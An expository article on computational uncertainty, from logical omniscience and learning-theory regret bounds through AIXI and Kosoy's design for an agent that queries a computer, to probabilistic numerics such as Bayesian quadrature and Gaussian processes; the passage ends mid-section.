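# Agents that resolve computational uncertainty by querying an external computer

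## Being uncertain about the result of a computation

Computational uncertainty, which much of the literature calls logical uncertainty, is uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation that one has not run. For example, arithmetic alone determines the ten-millionth decimal digit of π, and a short program can print it. Someone who has the program but has not run it still does not know the digit, and would need a probability to decide whether to accept a bet on it. One in ten for each possible digit seems about right.

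An agent with limited computing power is uncertain about what most programs will output. One way to model such an agent is to connect it to a computer, let it choose which programs to run, and have it learn from each output as it would from any other observation. Probability theory and learning theory both bear on whether this works, but their textbook forms ignore limits on computing power.

Guesses about computations can be well or badly informed. For example, someone might wonder whether a particular 1,000-digit number ending in 7 is prime. Roughly one in 2,300 numbers of that size is prime. The final 7 rules out divisibility by 2 and by 5, which raises the probability to about one in 920. If the sum of the digits is a multiple of 3, so is the number, and the probability drops to zero. Otherwise, it rises to about one in 610. These estimates changed because someone did a little arithmetic,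 without learning anything new about the outside world.

### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory does not allow any of those estimates. A probability distribution spreads weight over possible worlds, and the probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. Rain tomorrow can have a probability between 0 and 1 because it rains in only some of the worlds. But the ten-millionth digit of π is the same in all of them, so the statement that names the correct digit has probability 1 and the other nine have probability 0. The probability axioms give the same result. Logical truths have probability 1, and if A entails B then B is at least as probable as A. The axioms of arithmetic entail the digit, so anyone who is certain of them must also be certain of the digit. This requirement is called logical omniscience, and Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*,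 states it as a duty to assign probability 1 to every logical consequence of what one knows.

The Dutch book argument is a familiar defense of the axioms. It says that a person whose probabilities violate them will accept bets that together lose money however things turn out. Suppose she trades tickets that pay a dollar if a given digit is correct, at ten cents each. A bookmaker who has run the program can buy the right ticket from her and make ninety cents in every possible world. So her probability of one in ten for each digit, though sensible, is irrational by this test. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment, makes the general point that whoever has worked out more of the consequences can take money from whoever has worked out fewer.

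The statistician I. J. Good thought probability theory should allow a probability to change through thinking alone. He called this "dynamic probability" and applied it to computer chess. Both players see the whole board, and the position already determines who would win with perfect play, but a player's probability of winning still changes as she looks further ahead. In Good's view, two equivalent statements need equal probabilities only once the reasoner has seen that they are equivalent.

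In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking revised the foundations of personal probability to allow for uncertainty about the result of a computation. His *Slightly more realistic personal probability* takes up a complaint by Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory, that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even where the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking replaced logical possibility with possibility for a particular person at a particular time. A statement is possible for her if she does not know it to be false, and she can know p and know that p implies q without yet having concluded q. Before she runs a program to compute the digit, then, all ten digits are possible for her, and one in ten is a coherent price for a bet on any of them. If a bookmaker who already knows the digit profits from her bets, that shows only that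 he knew more than she did. She learns something by running the program, much as she would by looking out of the window.

This makes the estimate permissible, but not necessarily accurate. Someone who gives probability 0.9 to the digit 3 for no reason is just as coherent until the program has run. Demski and Garrabrant explain why correcting an arbitrary starting guess with each new proof doesn't solve the problem in general. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a theory as rich as arithmetic. A reasoner with computable beliefs therefore starts without a correct hypothesis, and its beliefs can swing back and forth without settling as it updates on more true theorems. They allow an exception for a restricted domain with a carefully chosen prior, which matters for an agent that only wants to predict the outputs of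 certain programs. Logical induction is another solution, which weakens the Dutch book test to cover only bets that someone could work out quickly.

Some philosophers would rather keep omniscience as an ideal. Lopez-Wild recounts Jennifer Carr's argument that a theory that excuses some human limits, such as a small memory, but not others, such as a weakness for delusional reasoning, can only draw the line between them by convention. David Thorstad replies that the fixed architecture of a mind, such as its working memory capacity, provides a principled line. As a compromise, Lopez-Wild proposes an agent that can compute whatever a Turing machine can, with no limit on time or memory. This proposal is general, but it leaves out uncertainty about computations such as the ten-millionth digit of π. The agent can simply compute the digit, so the questions of what it should believe beforehand and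 whether the digit is worth computing never arise.

### How learning theory scores an agent

Learning theorists judge an agent by its results over time, which gives a reason to prefer one coherent guess to another. They usually study agents in the setting of reinforcement learning. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes this setting as a cycle. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all steps so far. A *policy* assigns an action to every history. An *environment* gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. For example, an environment could be a gambling machine whose left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and whose right lever does so with probability 0.3. A policy for it could be "pull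 left until it fails twice in a row, then switch".

The agent does not know which environment it faces. Its *hypothesis class* is the set of environments it considers, and its *prior* is the weight it gives each one before observing anything. Suppose a gambler knows that one lever pays out 60% of the time and the other 30%, but not which is which. Her class has two members, and she might give each a weight of one half. Her problem is *realizable* if the true environment is in the class and has positive weight. If the levers swap payout rates at noon, the problem is *nonrealizable* because neither of her hypotheses fully describes the machine.

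*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true hypothesis. Over 100 pulls the best policy earns 60 on average. A gambler who simply alternates earns 45, so her regret is 15, and it keeps growing at the same rate for as long as she plays. A *regret bound* is a proven upper limit on regret that holds for every hypothesis in the class. Suppose she tries each lever n times and then stays with whichever paid more. The trial costs her 0.3n, because n pulls go to the bad lever. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the bad lever comes out level or ahead to e^(−0.045n). Over T pulls her expected regret is therefore at most

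0.3n + 0.3T·e^(−0.045n).

With 10,000 pulls and n = 205, the loss is about 62 out of an attainable 6,000. With a million pulls and n = 308, it is about 93 out of 600,000. The loss per pull shrinks toward zero whichever lever is good, and in that sense she has learned which one it is.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, considers guarantees of this type close to what learning means. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she says an agent has learned a fact when its behavior is optimal given that fact. The alternative standard is Bayes-optimality, the highest expected reward under the agent's own prior. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over the universes in its prior, but Kosoy objects that we only ever observe one universe, and a good average does not guarantee good performance in it, whereas a regret bound covers each hypothesis separately.

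Some hypothesis classes have no useful regret bound. Kosoy gives an example with two environments. In the first, action A leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, and action B leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the second, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that takes A with probability p has an expected regret of pT in the first environment and (1 − p)T in the second, so for any p, at least one of these is at least T/2. The zero-reward state is a *trap*, meaning that the transition into it is irreversible and good performance is no longer possible afterwards. Extra computing power does not help, because the agent cannot compute which environment it is in.

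Even without traps, an agent may need more data than it will ever get. *Sample complexity* is the amount of data an agent needs before its policy comes close to the best one. For the gambler with 10,000 pulls, 410 trial pulls were plenty. Kosoy's counterexample is a terminal with a password. The agent enters bits one at a time, and a correct string brings it to a rewarding state, while a wrong one sends it back to the start. With a 40-bit password, this environment has a very short description, and an agent that knows the password needs only 40 steps to reach the reward. An agent without the password has to try about 550 billion strings on average. Such environments rule out a regret bound that grows only modestly with the length of the description and the number of steps between states.

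*Computing time* is separate from sample complexity. Suppose the terminal's password is instead the smaller prime factor of a number on the screen, and that number is the product of two 300-digit primes. The agent has all the data it needs before it types anything, so its sample complexity is zero. But it still lacks the result of a computation, and no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer produce that result in a human lifetime.

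### AIXI and its cheaper relatives

AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the extreme case of this disregard for computing time. Its hypothesis class contains every computable environment (and, strictly, some that one can only approximate from below). It weights each environment in proportion to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. This is a version of Occam's razor, since ten extra bits of program cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. AIXI predicts with the weighted mixture of all these environments and searches through every possible future to choose the actions with the highest expected reward.

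The prediction half needs very little data. Leike and Hutter restate a theorem of Ray Solomonoff, who devised the same kind of mixture for pure prediction. If a computable process generates the data, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities, summed over all time, total at most about 0.35K. For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the total stays below 350. AIXI's actions have no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter note that it explores too little to get rid of the bias in its prior, and Kosoy points out that it satisfies no regret bound over all computable environments, since some of them contain traps.

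AIXI also cannot be run, because computing its mixture requires adding up the weights of all programs that reproduce the data so far. Some programs run forever and print nothing more, and no general method identifies them, so at any moment the sum may still grow. Leike and Hutter studied how far AIXI is from being computable. Some uncomputable quantities are "limit computable", which means that a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually get it right, although no one can tell when. AIXI is not even limit computable, because two actions may have exactly equal value and it is too hard to determine whether they do. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within some small margin of the best is limit computable, but it is still far from a machine that can act by a deadline.

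Kosoy reviews the obvious fix, which is to keep only hypotheses that take little compute to run. A time penalty on the programs in the prior, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, typically yields an agent that is computable but far too slow to be practical. Much smaller classes of hypotheses do better. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and the action, as in a simple board game. If there are few states and no traps, an agent can approach Bayes-optimality in a reasonable time. With traps, just approximating the best policy is NP-hard even for a handful of deterministic hypotheses (at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast method). Such small classes are also far too limited to describe the real world.

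An agent can usually plan well only for hypotheses it has enough compute to simulate, and much of the world requires more, including other agents of its own size. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, neither simulation ends. The true world is therefore outside the agent's hypothesis class. Even AIXI has this problem in any world that contains a second AIXI, because such a world is not computable.

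Bayesian learning still has one guarantee in the nonrealizable case. If a hypothesis has prior weight w, the agent's mixture assigns any sequence of data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis assigns it. The agent's total log loss in bits therefore exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most log₂(1/w), which is three bits for a weight of one eighth. Many other guarantees fail. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the posterior may oscillate forever, which can happen even with a fair coin. Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads one time in three and that it lands heads two times in three. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis against the first and each tail halves them, so the odds follow a random walk and the agent keeps becoming nearly certain of one false hypothesis and then the other. A forecaster loses little from this, but an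 agent that acts on its near-certainties can lose a lot, and the optimality results that Demski and Garrabrant cite for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. Kosoy finds that the theory of nonrealizable prediction is rich, while that of nonrealizable reinforcement learning is thin. Her own approach to this gap replaces the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, called a credal set.

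Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent smaller than the world may have exactly the right theory of it, including the physics and the initial conditions, and still be able to work out the consequences only roughly. The program for the true hypothesis can be short enough to store even when running it takes far too much computation. An agent that discards every hypothesis it cannot simulate discards that program. It could instead keep the program, hold probabilities about its output in the manner of Good and Hacking, and use a computer to run whatever related programs it can, which is roughly what Kosoy has proposed. If such an agent treats a program's output as an observation, does it regain the guarantees of learning theory even though it cannot compute everything?

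## An agent connected to a computer

Kosoy described an agent of this kind in 2019, in an online discussion with Demski, and named the design *Turing reinforcement learning*. It is a reinforcement learner connected to a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. She presented it as a rough idea and had not worked out the details. In her later writing, she calls the part of the agent that learns the "core" and the computer the "envelope".

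### One cycle

Suppose the agent plays a gambling machine with two levers. Every day at noon, the machine displays a new 50-digit number and gives the agent one minute to pull a lever. The number determines which lever pays 1, and the other pays nothing.

The agent first submits a program to the computer with a time limit. For example, it might submit a program that tries to divide the displayed number by 2, 3, 4 and so on until it finds a factor, with a limit of thirty seconds. If the program finishes in time, the computer returns the factor. Otherwise it returns nothing, and the agent learns only that the program needs more than thirty seconds, which suggests that the number has no small factors. The agent updates its beliefs on the result, then either submits another program or pulls a lever. If it pulls a lever, it observes the reward and updates its beliefs again.

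In Kosoy's later notation, every action and every observation has one component for the outside world and one for the computer. A policy therefore determines which programs the agent runs as well as what it does in the outside world. Two agents that always act the same way in the outside world have different policies if they run different programs. Kosoy has suggested that such a policy reflects, in a sense, the agent's conscious thoughts.

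The agent starts with some knowledge of how the computer behaves. Its prior rules out inconsistent answers, so if a program returned 7 yesterday, the agent is certain that it will return 7 today. Without this constraint, the agent might treat the computer like another gambling machine and run the same program hundreds of times to estimate how often it returns 7. A designer could also build in some facts about what programs mean, such as that a program that runs P and adds 1 must return one more than P does. Kosoy doubted that a practical agent could start with anything close to the ability to prove theorems about programs from the axioms of arithmetic. Its beliefs must therefore reflect some facts about programs but not all of them, and representing such beliefs is itself a hard problem.

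Beliefs about programs also give the agent a new way to describe the world. It can consider the hypothesis that program P, when given the displayed number, outputs the name of the lever that pays, "left" or "right". The agent can hold this hypothesis without knowing any of P's outputs. The hypothesis is incomplete, because it doesn't predict tomorrow's number or anything else about the world, but it is still useful if it is true. Running P then helps the agent predict which lever will pay. Once the agent is confident in the hypothesis, a win on the left lever is also evidence that P outputs "left" for that number, even if the agent never runs P.

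In ordinary reinforcement learning, Kosoy points out, the allocation of computing time is static, because a hypothesis is either in the prior or not. If the agent has one minute per decision, its designer has to leave out any hypothesis that takes ten minutes to evaluate, however plausible it is. An agent with a computer can store that hypothesis as a program and decide whether and when to run it. It could skip the program on days when little is at stake, or run it overnight. These decisions also take computing time, so the agent gains only if they take little time compared with running the programs. Kosoy expected this kind of agent to satisfy stronger guarantees than an ordinary reinforcement learner with the same resources, and thought a proof could start from regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses.

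### Reasoning before observing

Kosoy's main example shows how an agent could use its free time to learn something that would take far too long to learn from the outside world. Her version has no numbers, so the ones below are only illustrative.

Let P1 be a short but slow program that is 100 bits long and takes ten minutes to run. Let H1 be the hypothesis that P1 outputs the paying lever when given the displayed number, and suppose that H1 is true. Each day the agent sees which lever paid, and a wrong program has about an even chance of matching that result, so each day eliminates about half of the remaining wrong programs. There are 2^100 programs of 100 bits, so the agent needs about 100 days to learn H1. Even then, it still wins only half the time, because it has one minute to choose a lever and can't finish running P1 in time.

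Let P2 be a program that gives the same output as P1 on every input, but is 20,000 bits long and runs in a millisecond. Let H2 be the hypothesis that P2 outputs the paying lever. H2 is also true, and an agent that knew it could win every day. But at one bit per day, learning H2 from the machine alone would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

Finally, let M be the hypothesis that P1 and P2 are equivalent. M is purely mathematical, so the agent can learn it without interacting with the machine. It picks a 50-digit number at random, runs P1 on it, and checks which candidates for P2 give the same answer. Identifying P2 takes about 20,000 such runs, and the computer can do 144 a day, so the agent finishes in about 139 days. H1 and M together imply H2, so the agent can now run P2 and win.

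| What the agent learns | Days at the machine | Runs of P1 to learn M | Time needed | Can it win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 alone | 100 | 0 | 100 days | No, P1 is too slow |
| H2 directly | 20,000 | 0 | 55 years | Yes |
| H1, then M | 100 | 20,000 | 239 days | Yes |

If the agent loses half a point per day until it can win, its regret is about 120 with the computer and 10,000 without it. If the agent had studied P1 before it first saw the machine, it could start winning after about 100 days.

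Kosoy generalizes this to a desideratum. For any purely mathematical hypothesis M and any hypothesis H about the physical world, the agent should learn to exploit M and H together, given enough mathematical samples relative to the complexity of M and enough physical samples relative to the complexity of H. She measures complexity by prior probability, so a hypothesis with a prior weight of 2^(−100) has a complexity of 100 bits. An agent that learned only from the machine would need enough days of play to learn the 20,000 bits of P2, whereas an agent that met Kosoy's desideratum would need only enough to learn the 100 bits of H1. She thought one could plausibly make this rigorous, but in 2019 she had no proof that any agent satisfies it.

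The example covers the number of samples the agent needs but leaves out the computation needed to find the right hypothesis. One hundred days of results are enough in principle to single out P1, but an agent that tried all 2^100 candidates at a millisecond each would need about 40 quintillion years. Searching for P2 among programs of 20,000 bits would take far longer. A practical agent would need a much more structured class of hypotheses, in which it can find good candidates without trying them all.

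The example also requires that P1 has a fast equivalent and that P1 is slow but not hopelessly slow. As far as published work shows, neither condition holds for the terminal whose password is a prime factor of a 600-digit number, so free time helps an agent little there.

Even when the method works, the agent never becomes certain that P1 and P2 agree on every input. Kosoy later noted that learning about computations often requires random sampling, because in the worst case a program could behave differently on exactly the inputs a predictable agent would test. If a candidate for P2 is wrong on 1% of inputs, 500 random tests miss the problem about 0.7% of the time. A candidate that survives many more tests may still be wrong occasionally, but an error on one input in a thousand wastes only one pull in a thousand, so the agent can earn nearly the full reward without a proof.

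In a later variant of the design, all of the free time comes first. Kosoy divides the agent into a Learner, a Simulator and a Controller. During training, the Learner runs experiments on the Simulator, a universal computer, and then writes a program for the Controller, which handles all interaction with the outside world. The Learner cannot access outside observations during training, so in the lever example it could discover M but not H1, and would have to write a program that can still learn H1 at the machine.

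### Do agents need logic?

Kosoy came up with the design while discussing with Demski whether a theory of intelligent agents has to include logic. She had argued that hypotheses do not need an internal language of propositions, because an agent can judge them by how well they predict its observations. Demski answered that the same kind of argument would make prediction unnecessary, since reward is what ultimately matters and an agent could try out strategies and keep the ones that earn high reward. Yet prediction seems central to intelligence, because it lets an agent learn a lot by watching before it acts.

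Demski thinks logic is useful for a similar reason, which is that an agent can learn a lot by reasoning before it observes a situation. It can set itself mathematical puzzles, which require no new data from the world. In chess, one of his examples, thinking time should limit an agent's progress once it understands the rules, rather than the number of games it has played. If he saw an agent learn chess quickly, he would suspect that it was learning from simulated games.

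Kosoy prefers to start from what an algorithm achieves, because we can only speculate about what happens inside an intelligent agent. Regret bounds concern only reward, not prediction. But the algorithms she uses to prove them rely on posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for it. Predictions determine those probabilities, so the agent has a clear reason to make them. She wanted an equally precise account of what an agent gains from making up puzzles. She was not convinced that logic has any such connection to reward, though she said she would be very interested to be proved wrong. She also pointed out that an agent needs some training just to learn the rules of chess. Demski agreed, but said that this training might still be far too little to learn to play well from experience.

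They also disagreed about programs that the agent cannot run to the end. Demski did not want to limit the puzzles to programs that halt, since that might exclude something worth learning from. Kosoy replied that the agent would never run any program for more than a short time. She doubted that using proofs to learn about the rest would have any practical benefit that a simpler approach without logic could not also provide. Demski said he was not arguing that the agent needs proofs. He thought that an agent could test its ways of reasoning on programs it can run, and so get better at estimating the outputs of programs it can't. Kosoy saw merit in this and offered the example of P1 and P2 as a way to achieve it without formal logic. Demski accepted that her design captures some of what he had in mind.

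However, the example covers only part of Demski's idea. P1 is too slow for the one-minute deadline, but the agent can still run it overnight and check P2 against it. If P1 took a thousand years on larger inputs, the agent would have to trust P2 on those inputs without being able to check it. Demski's agent would need some basis for that trust, which the example doesn't provide.

Demski is also interested in how agents should behave when they can read each other's source code. He thinks a single game between such agents is much like a repeated one. Kosoy would study this by repeatedly pairing learning agents for single games and showing each the other's code, so they can learn from experience how to reason about code. She also described a game in which two programs receive each other's code and run until a random moment, and each must always have an answer ready. Suppose they play the Prisoner's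 Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program can start with "cooperate" as its answer, simulate the other program, and copy the simulation's answer. It never gets stuck in an endless loop of mutual simulation, because it always has an answer.

For example, suppose mutual cooperation gives each side 3, mutual defection gives each side 1, and a lone defector gets 5. The game has a one in a thousand chance of ending at each step, and the copying program needs ten steps to notice a defection. A program that always defects gets the 5 only if the game ends within those ten steps, which happens about 1% of the time. Its expected payoff is about 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating. Kosoy notes that two copying programs are in equilibrium if the game is likely to last long enough. The steps of the computation serve as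 the rounds of a repeated game, and neither program proves anything about the other.

Demski eventually suggested that he and Kosoy were using regret bounds for different purposes. In his view, she had a fairly fixed notion of regret and wanted algorithms that keep it low, while he wanted a notion of regret that would explain something he was trying to understand. For instance, people can estimate how likely a mathematical conjecture is to be true, and he wanted to know what it means to do this well. Logical induction had helped him with that question, even though it is far too slow to be how people do it. Kosoy did not accept this account of their difference, because she also works on refining the definition of regret. She said logical induction had influenced her too, by moving her from strict Bayesianism toward incomplete hypotheses, but she did not think logic was the important part of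 it.

The agent in her design could still use proofs, by submitting a program that searches for a proof that P1 and P2 are equivalent. A short proof could replace months of runs, but the agent would have to learn how far to trust the proof searcher, as it would with any other program. Formal logic would then be a tool that the agent may or may not find useful, which fits Kosoy's position better than Demski's. It is still an open question whether an agent needs something like logic to reason well about programs it cannot run.

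### Metacognitive agents

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy dropped the name "Turing reinforcement learning" because "reinforcement learning" suggests that the agent can learn its environment, which would mean the environment has no traps. She now calls the design a *metacognitive agent*. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and she hopes the agent can use what it learns about computations to improve its own learning algorithm. She also speculates that the design might describe conscious reasoning in humans.

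The new name reflects a larger ambition for the design. Traps can prevent an agent from learning by trial and error in the outside world, but running a program is usually much safer. Kosoy considers it reasonable to assume, as an approximation, that most programs have no irreversible harmful side effects, so a badly chosen program only wastes some computing time. An agent that survives long enough could then learn most facts about computations and use them to plan, even in a world where it cannot safely try every action.

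## Numerical methods as inference

Some algorithms already treat the result of a computation as an observation. Most of them estimate a number that has no exact formula, such as the area under a complicated curve. *Probabilistic numerics* is the study of numerical methods that return a probability distribution over the answer instead of a single estimate. For example, someone may know the formula for a curve but not how to integrate it. She can compute the curve's height at any finite number of points. Each height is a data point, and from a handful of them she can estimate both the area and her likely error.

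The curve is fixed, and she knows its formula. O'Hagan (1991), in *Bayes-Hermite quadrature*, explains that a Bayesian calls such a function random only because its value at a point is unknown until someone calculates it. The probabilities describe her knowledge, as Hacking's probabilities for a digit of π describe the knowledge of someone who has not yet run the program.

Oates and Sullivan (2019), in *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics*, trace the idea of treating numerical methods as inference to Henri Poincaré. In 1896 he wrote an unknown function as a power series with normally distributed coefficients and asked for its probable value at a new point, given its values at n others. In 1959 Albert Sul'din, a mathematician in Kazan, showed that the trapezoidal rule, a standard method for estimating integrals, has the smallest average squared error if the function is a random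 path of a certain kind. In 1972 Mike Larkin, who had worked for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, made the whole distribution the output of the computation. The idea received little attention, and the computers of the time could do little with it.

The statistician Persi Diaconis repeated Sul'din's result in "Bayesian Numerical Analysis" (1988) and asked which other classical methods are Bayesian estimates under some prior. *Bayesian Quadrature* (2026), a survey, credits him and O'Hagan with making the approach popular. In *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (2015), Hennig, Osborne and Girolami collected answers to Diaconis's question from several branches of numerical analysis and called for a general theory. Cockayne, Oates and colleagues gave formal definitions in *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (2017), and Hennig, Osborne and Kersting wrote a textbook on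 the field, *Probabilistic Numerics* (2022).

### Integrating a function from a few of its values

*Quadrature* is the numerical calculation of an integral. Bayesian quadrature starts with a prior over functions, conditions it on the integrand values computed so far, and derives a distribution over the integral.

Let f be a function on the interval from 0 to 1 with a known value at 0. The prior on f is *Brownian motion*, a continuous but very jagged random path. Over any stretch of length h, the path changes by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance h, and changes over separate stretches are independent. Divide the interval into n equal steps of length h = 1/n and compute f at the ends of each step.

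Consider one step, where f has the value a at the left end and b at the right. The path between them is still uncertain, but both of its ends are now fixed. Its mean is the straight line from a to b, so the expected area under it is that of a trapezoid, h(a + b)/2. The variance of the area is the double integral of the covariance between the path's heights at distances s and t from the left end:

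∫₀ʰ∫₀ʰ (min(s, t) − st/h) ds dt = h³/3 − h³/4 = h³/12.

Once the values at the ends of each step are known, the paths within different steps are independent, so the expected areas and the variances both add. The posterior mean of the integral is therefore the sum of the trapezoids, which is the trapezoidal rule. The posterior variance is n · (1/n)³/12 = 1/(12n²), and the standard deviation is about 0.29/n.

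For f(x) = x² and n = 4, the five computed values are 0, 0.0625, 0.25, 0.5625 and 1, and the trapezoidal rule gives 0.34375. The true integral is 1/3, so the estimate is off by 0.0104. The posterior standard deviation is 0.072, about seven times the actual error.

More points make this mismatch worse. For x², the real error is 1/(6n²), so doubling the number of steps divides the error by four but only halves the standard deviation. The mismatch arises partly because the prior fixes in advance how far the path typically moves. Multiplying the prior variance by a constant leaves the estimate unchanged and multiplies the posterior variance by the same constant. Oates and Sullivan describe a common remedy, which is to choose the constant that makes the computed values most probable. For Brownian motion, this constant is the sum of the squared changes from one point to the next, which is 0.328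 for the five values above.

| Steps | Real error for x² | Standard deviation, fixed scale | Standard deviation, fitted scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0104 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 0.00042 | 0.0144 | 0.0037 |
| 100 | 0.000017 | 0.0029 | 0.00033 |

Fitting the scale helps, but with 100 steps the standard deviation is still twenty times the real error, because x² is far smoother than a Brownian motion path at any scale.

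### Calibration depends on the prior

A distribution is *calibrated* if its stated errors match the real ones over many problems. The Brownian prior overstated the error for x², but it can also understate the error badly. For example, in the function x² + sin²(4πx), the added wave is zero at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the five computed values are the same as before, and so are the estimate and the standard deviation. But the wave adds 0.5 to the true integral, so the estimate is now off by 0.49, about seven times the stated error.

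The five values do not distinguish the two functions, so no way of processing them can fix this. Only the prior can make one function more plausible than the other.

Hennig and colleagues show the same dependence with two priors. They first integrated a smooth function, exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), from −3 to 3. The first prior, a close relative of the Brownian prior, again reproduced the trapezoidal rule, and its estimated error shrank much more slowly than the actual error. The second prior, which strongly favors smooth functions, gave an estimate that converged much faster, and its estimated error shrank at about the same rate as the actual error. On a jagged function drawn at random from the first prior, the first prior was perfectly calibrated, while the second gave poor estimates and far too small an estimated error. Strong assumptions save computation if they are true, but otherwise they produce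 errors that the error estimate does not reflect.

Many priors can lead to the same classical method, so the method's success does not show which prior to adopt. Brownian priors of different scales, for example, all give the trapezoidal rule and differ only in the error they predict. *Optimality Criteria for Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (2019) makes the related argument that probabilistic numerical methods should not be judged only by the average error of their estimates, because their main purpose is to quantify uncertainty.

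### When the values do not affect the variance

The variance 1/(12n²) depends on the number of points n but not on the values of f. More generally, under any fixed Gaussian prior, meaning a prior under which the values at any set of points are jointly normal, the posterior variance depends only on where f is evaluated. The best set of points can therefore be computed before the first evaluation. For Brownian motion, it is the evenly spaced grid.

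Using the points 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, which are concentrated where x² is steepest, raises the standard deviation from 0.072 to 0.110 and more than doubles the real error, to 0.024. Fitting the scale of the prior makes the stated error depend on the function's values, but it multiplies the variance for every possible set of points by the same number, so the even grid still has the lowest variance.

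This is an odd sort of learning, because an agent connected to a computer should be able to run different programs in response to a surprising output. Under a fixed Gaussian prior, a surprising value changes the estimate but doesn't help the agent choose where to look next. Oates and Sullivan cite a similar theorem by Henryk Woźniakowski that needs no prior. It shows that for linear problems such as integration, choosing points adaptively does not reduce the worst-case error. Adaptive choice can help in nonlinear problems, and in practice the results are also needed to decide when to stop.

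Richer priors can make adaptive choice useful. Hennig and colleagues tested an algorithm called WSABI on a 19-dimensional integral from astronomy, which measures how well a two-planet model explains simulated observations of a star. WSABI's prior encodes the fact that the integrand is never negative, which makes the posterior variance depend on the observed values, and the algorithm picks each point to reduce that variance. In running time, it became accurate much sooner than two Monte Carlo methods, which average over random points. A simpler Bayesian method that used randomly chosen points did about as well as plain Monte Carlo. Hennig and colleagues take this as a sign that active selection is crucial, but WSABI also had the better prior, so the comparison does not separate the two advantages. WSABI also aims to minimize the variance of an integral, whereas an agent would rather choose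 evaluations for their value to a decision.

### Other numerical problems

Quadrature is one case of a general scheme. Cockayne and colleagues define a probabilistic numerical method by two components. The *information operator* specifies which finite list of numbers the computer returns about the unknown function. The *belief update operator* maps a prior and that list to a distribution over the answer. A classical method is the special case in which the distribution puts all its weight on one number. A probabilistic numerical method is Bayesian if its output is the conditional distribution of the answer given the list.

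The recipe of Hennig and colleagues adds a rule for choosing the next computation. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *probabilistic numerics*, a description of its group's research, calls numerical methods "acting machines" for this reason. Together, these pieces amount to a small version of Kosoy's agent, with a prior over the results of computations, a way to request results and a rule for updating on them. Hennig and colleagues list classical methods that fit the recipe:

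| Problem | What is unknown | One observation | Classical method recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | The integrand and its integral | The integrand's value at a point | Trapezoidal rule and others |
| Linear equations | The inverse of a matrix | The matrix times a chosen vector | Conjugate gradients |
| Minimizing a function | The function's curvature | The change in slope along a step | BFGS |
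| Differential equations | The solution curve | The slope at an estimated point | Runge–Kutta |

Differential equations are harder to treat as inference than integrals. A solver has to compute the slope at its current estimate of the solution, and because that estimate is slightly wrong, each observation of the slope is slightly wrong too. Oates and Sullivan report that only about half of the published methods are even approximately Bayesian.

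Exact Bayesian methods are desirable partly because they combine well. Scientific programs often pass the result of one numerical method to another. *Probabilistic Integration* (2015) points out that each method usually returns a single number, whose error the user neglects. Cockayne and colleagues studied when a chain of Bayesian methods produces a meaningful final distribution. With such a distribution, a user could see which step contributes most to the final error and spend more computing time there. Hennig and colleagues also see a use for this in autonomous machines, which could stop a calculation early if its inputs are only rough estimates.

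The most important case for what follows is solving the linear equations Ax = b for x, where A is a known matrix with thousands of rows and b is a known vector. Solving them exactly may take too long, but multiplying A by a chosen vector is much faster. The method of conjugate gradients improves an estimate of x using one such multiplication per step. Hennig showed that under certain Gaussian priors over the inverse of A, the posterior means exactly match the method's successive estimates. As with the trapezoidal rule, these priors imply different levels of uncertainty. They have more free parameters than a typical run has observations, so the observations alone cannot determine which prior is right.

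The Bayesian view is still useful when the uncertainty is poorly calibrated, because it lets an algorithm use what it learns in one computation to speed up the next. Hennig and colleagues solved 40 related sets of linear equations to remove the blur from a sequence of astronomical images. Ordinary conjugate gradients started from scratch each time. When they instead used the final estimate of the inverse from one problem as the prior mean for the next, the initial error fell by about a factor of ten over the sequence, and later problems needed fewer steps. Specialists in linear algebra had already found a similar method, but they needed a difficult separate derivation, while the Bayesian version treats it as ordinary learning from earlier data.

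### Uncertainty from unfinished computation

An agent usually has limited data and limited computing time, and both should make it less certain. *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adds the two kinds of uncertainty together exactly.

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Brownian motion is an example. Its covariance function, or *kernel*, specifies how strongly the values at two points vary together. Given n noisy measurements, the best prediction at a new point is a weighted sum of the kernel's values between that point and the measured ones. Finding the weights requires solving n linear equations, which takes on the order of n³ operations. For the largest dataset in their experiments, with 57,247 training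 points, n³ is about 190 trillion.

People therefore use approximations and usually treat the approximate answer as exact. Wenger and colleagues instead treat the weights as unknown and learn about them from computations.

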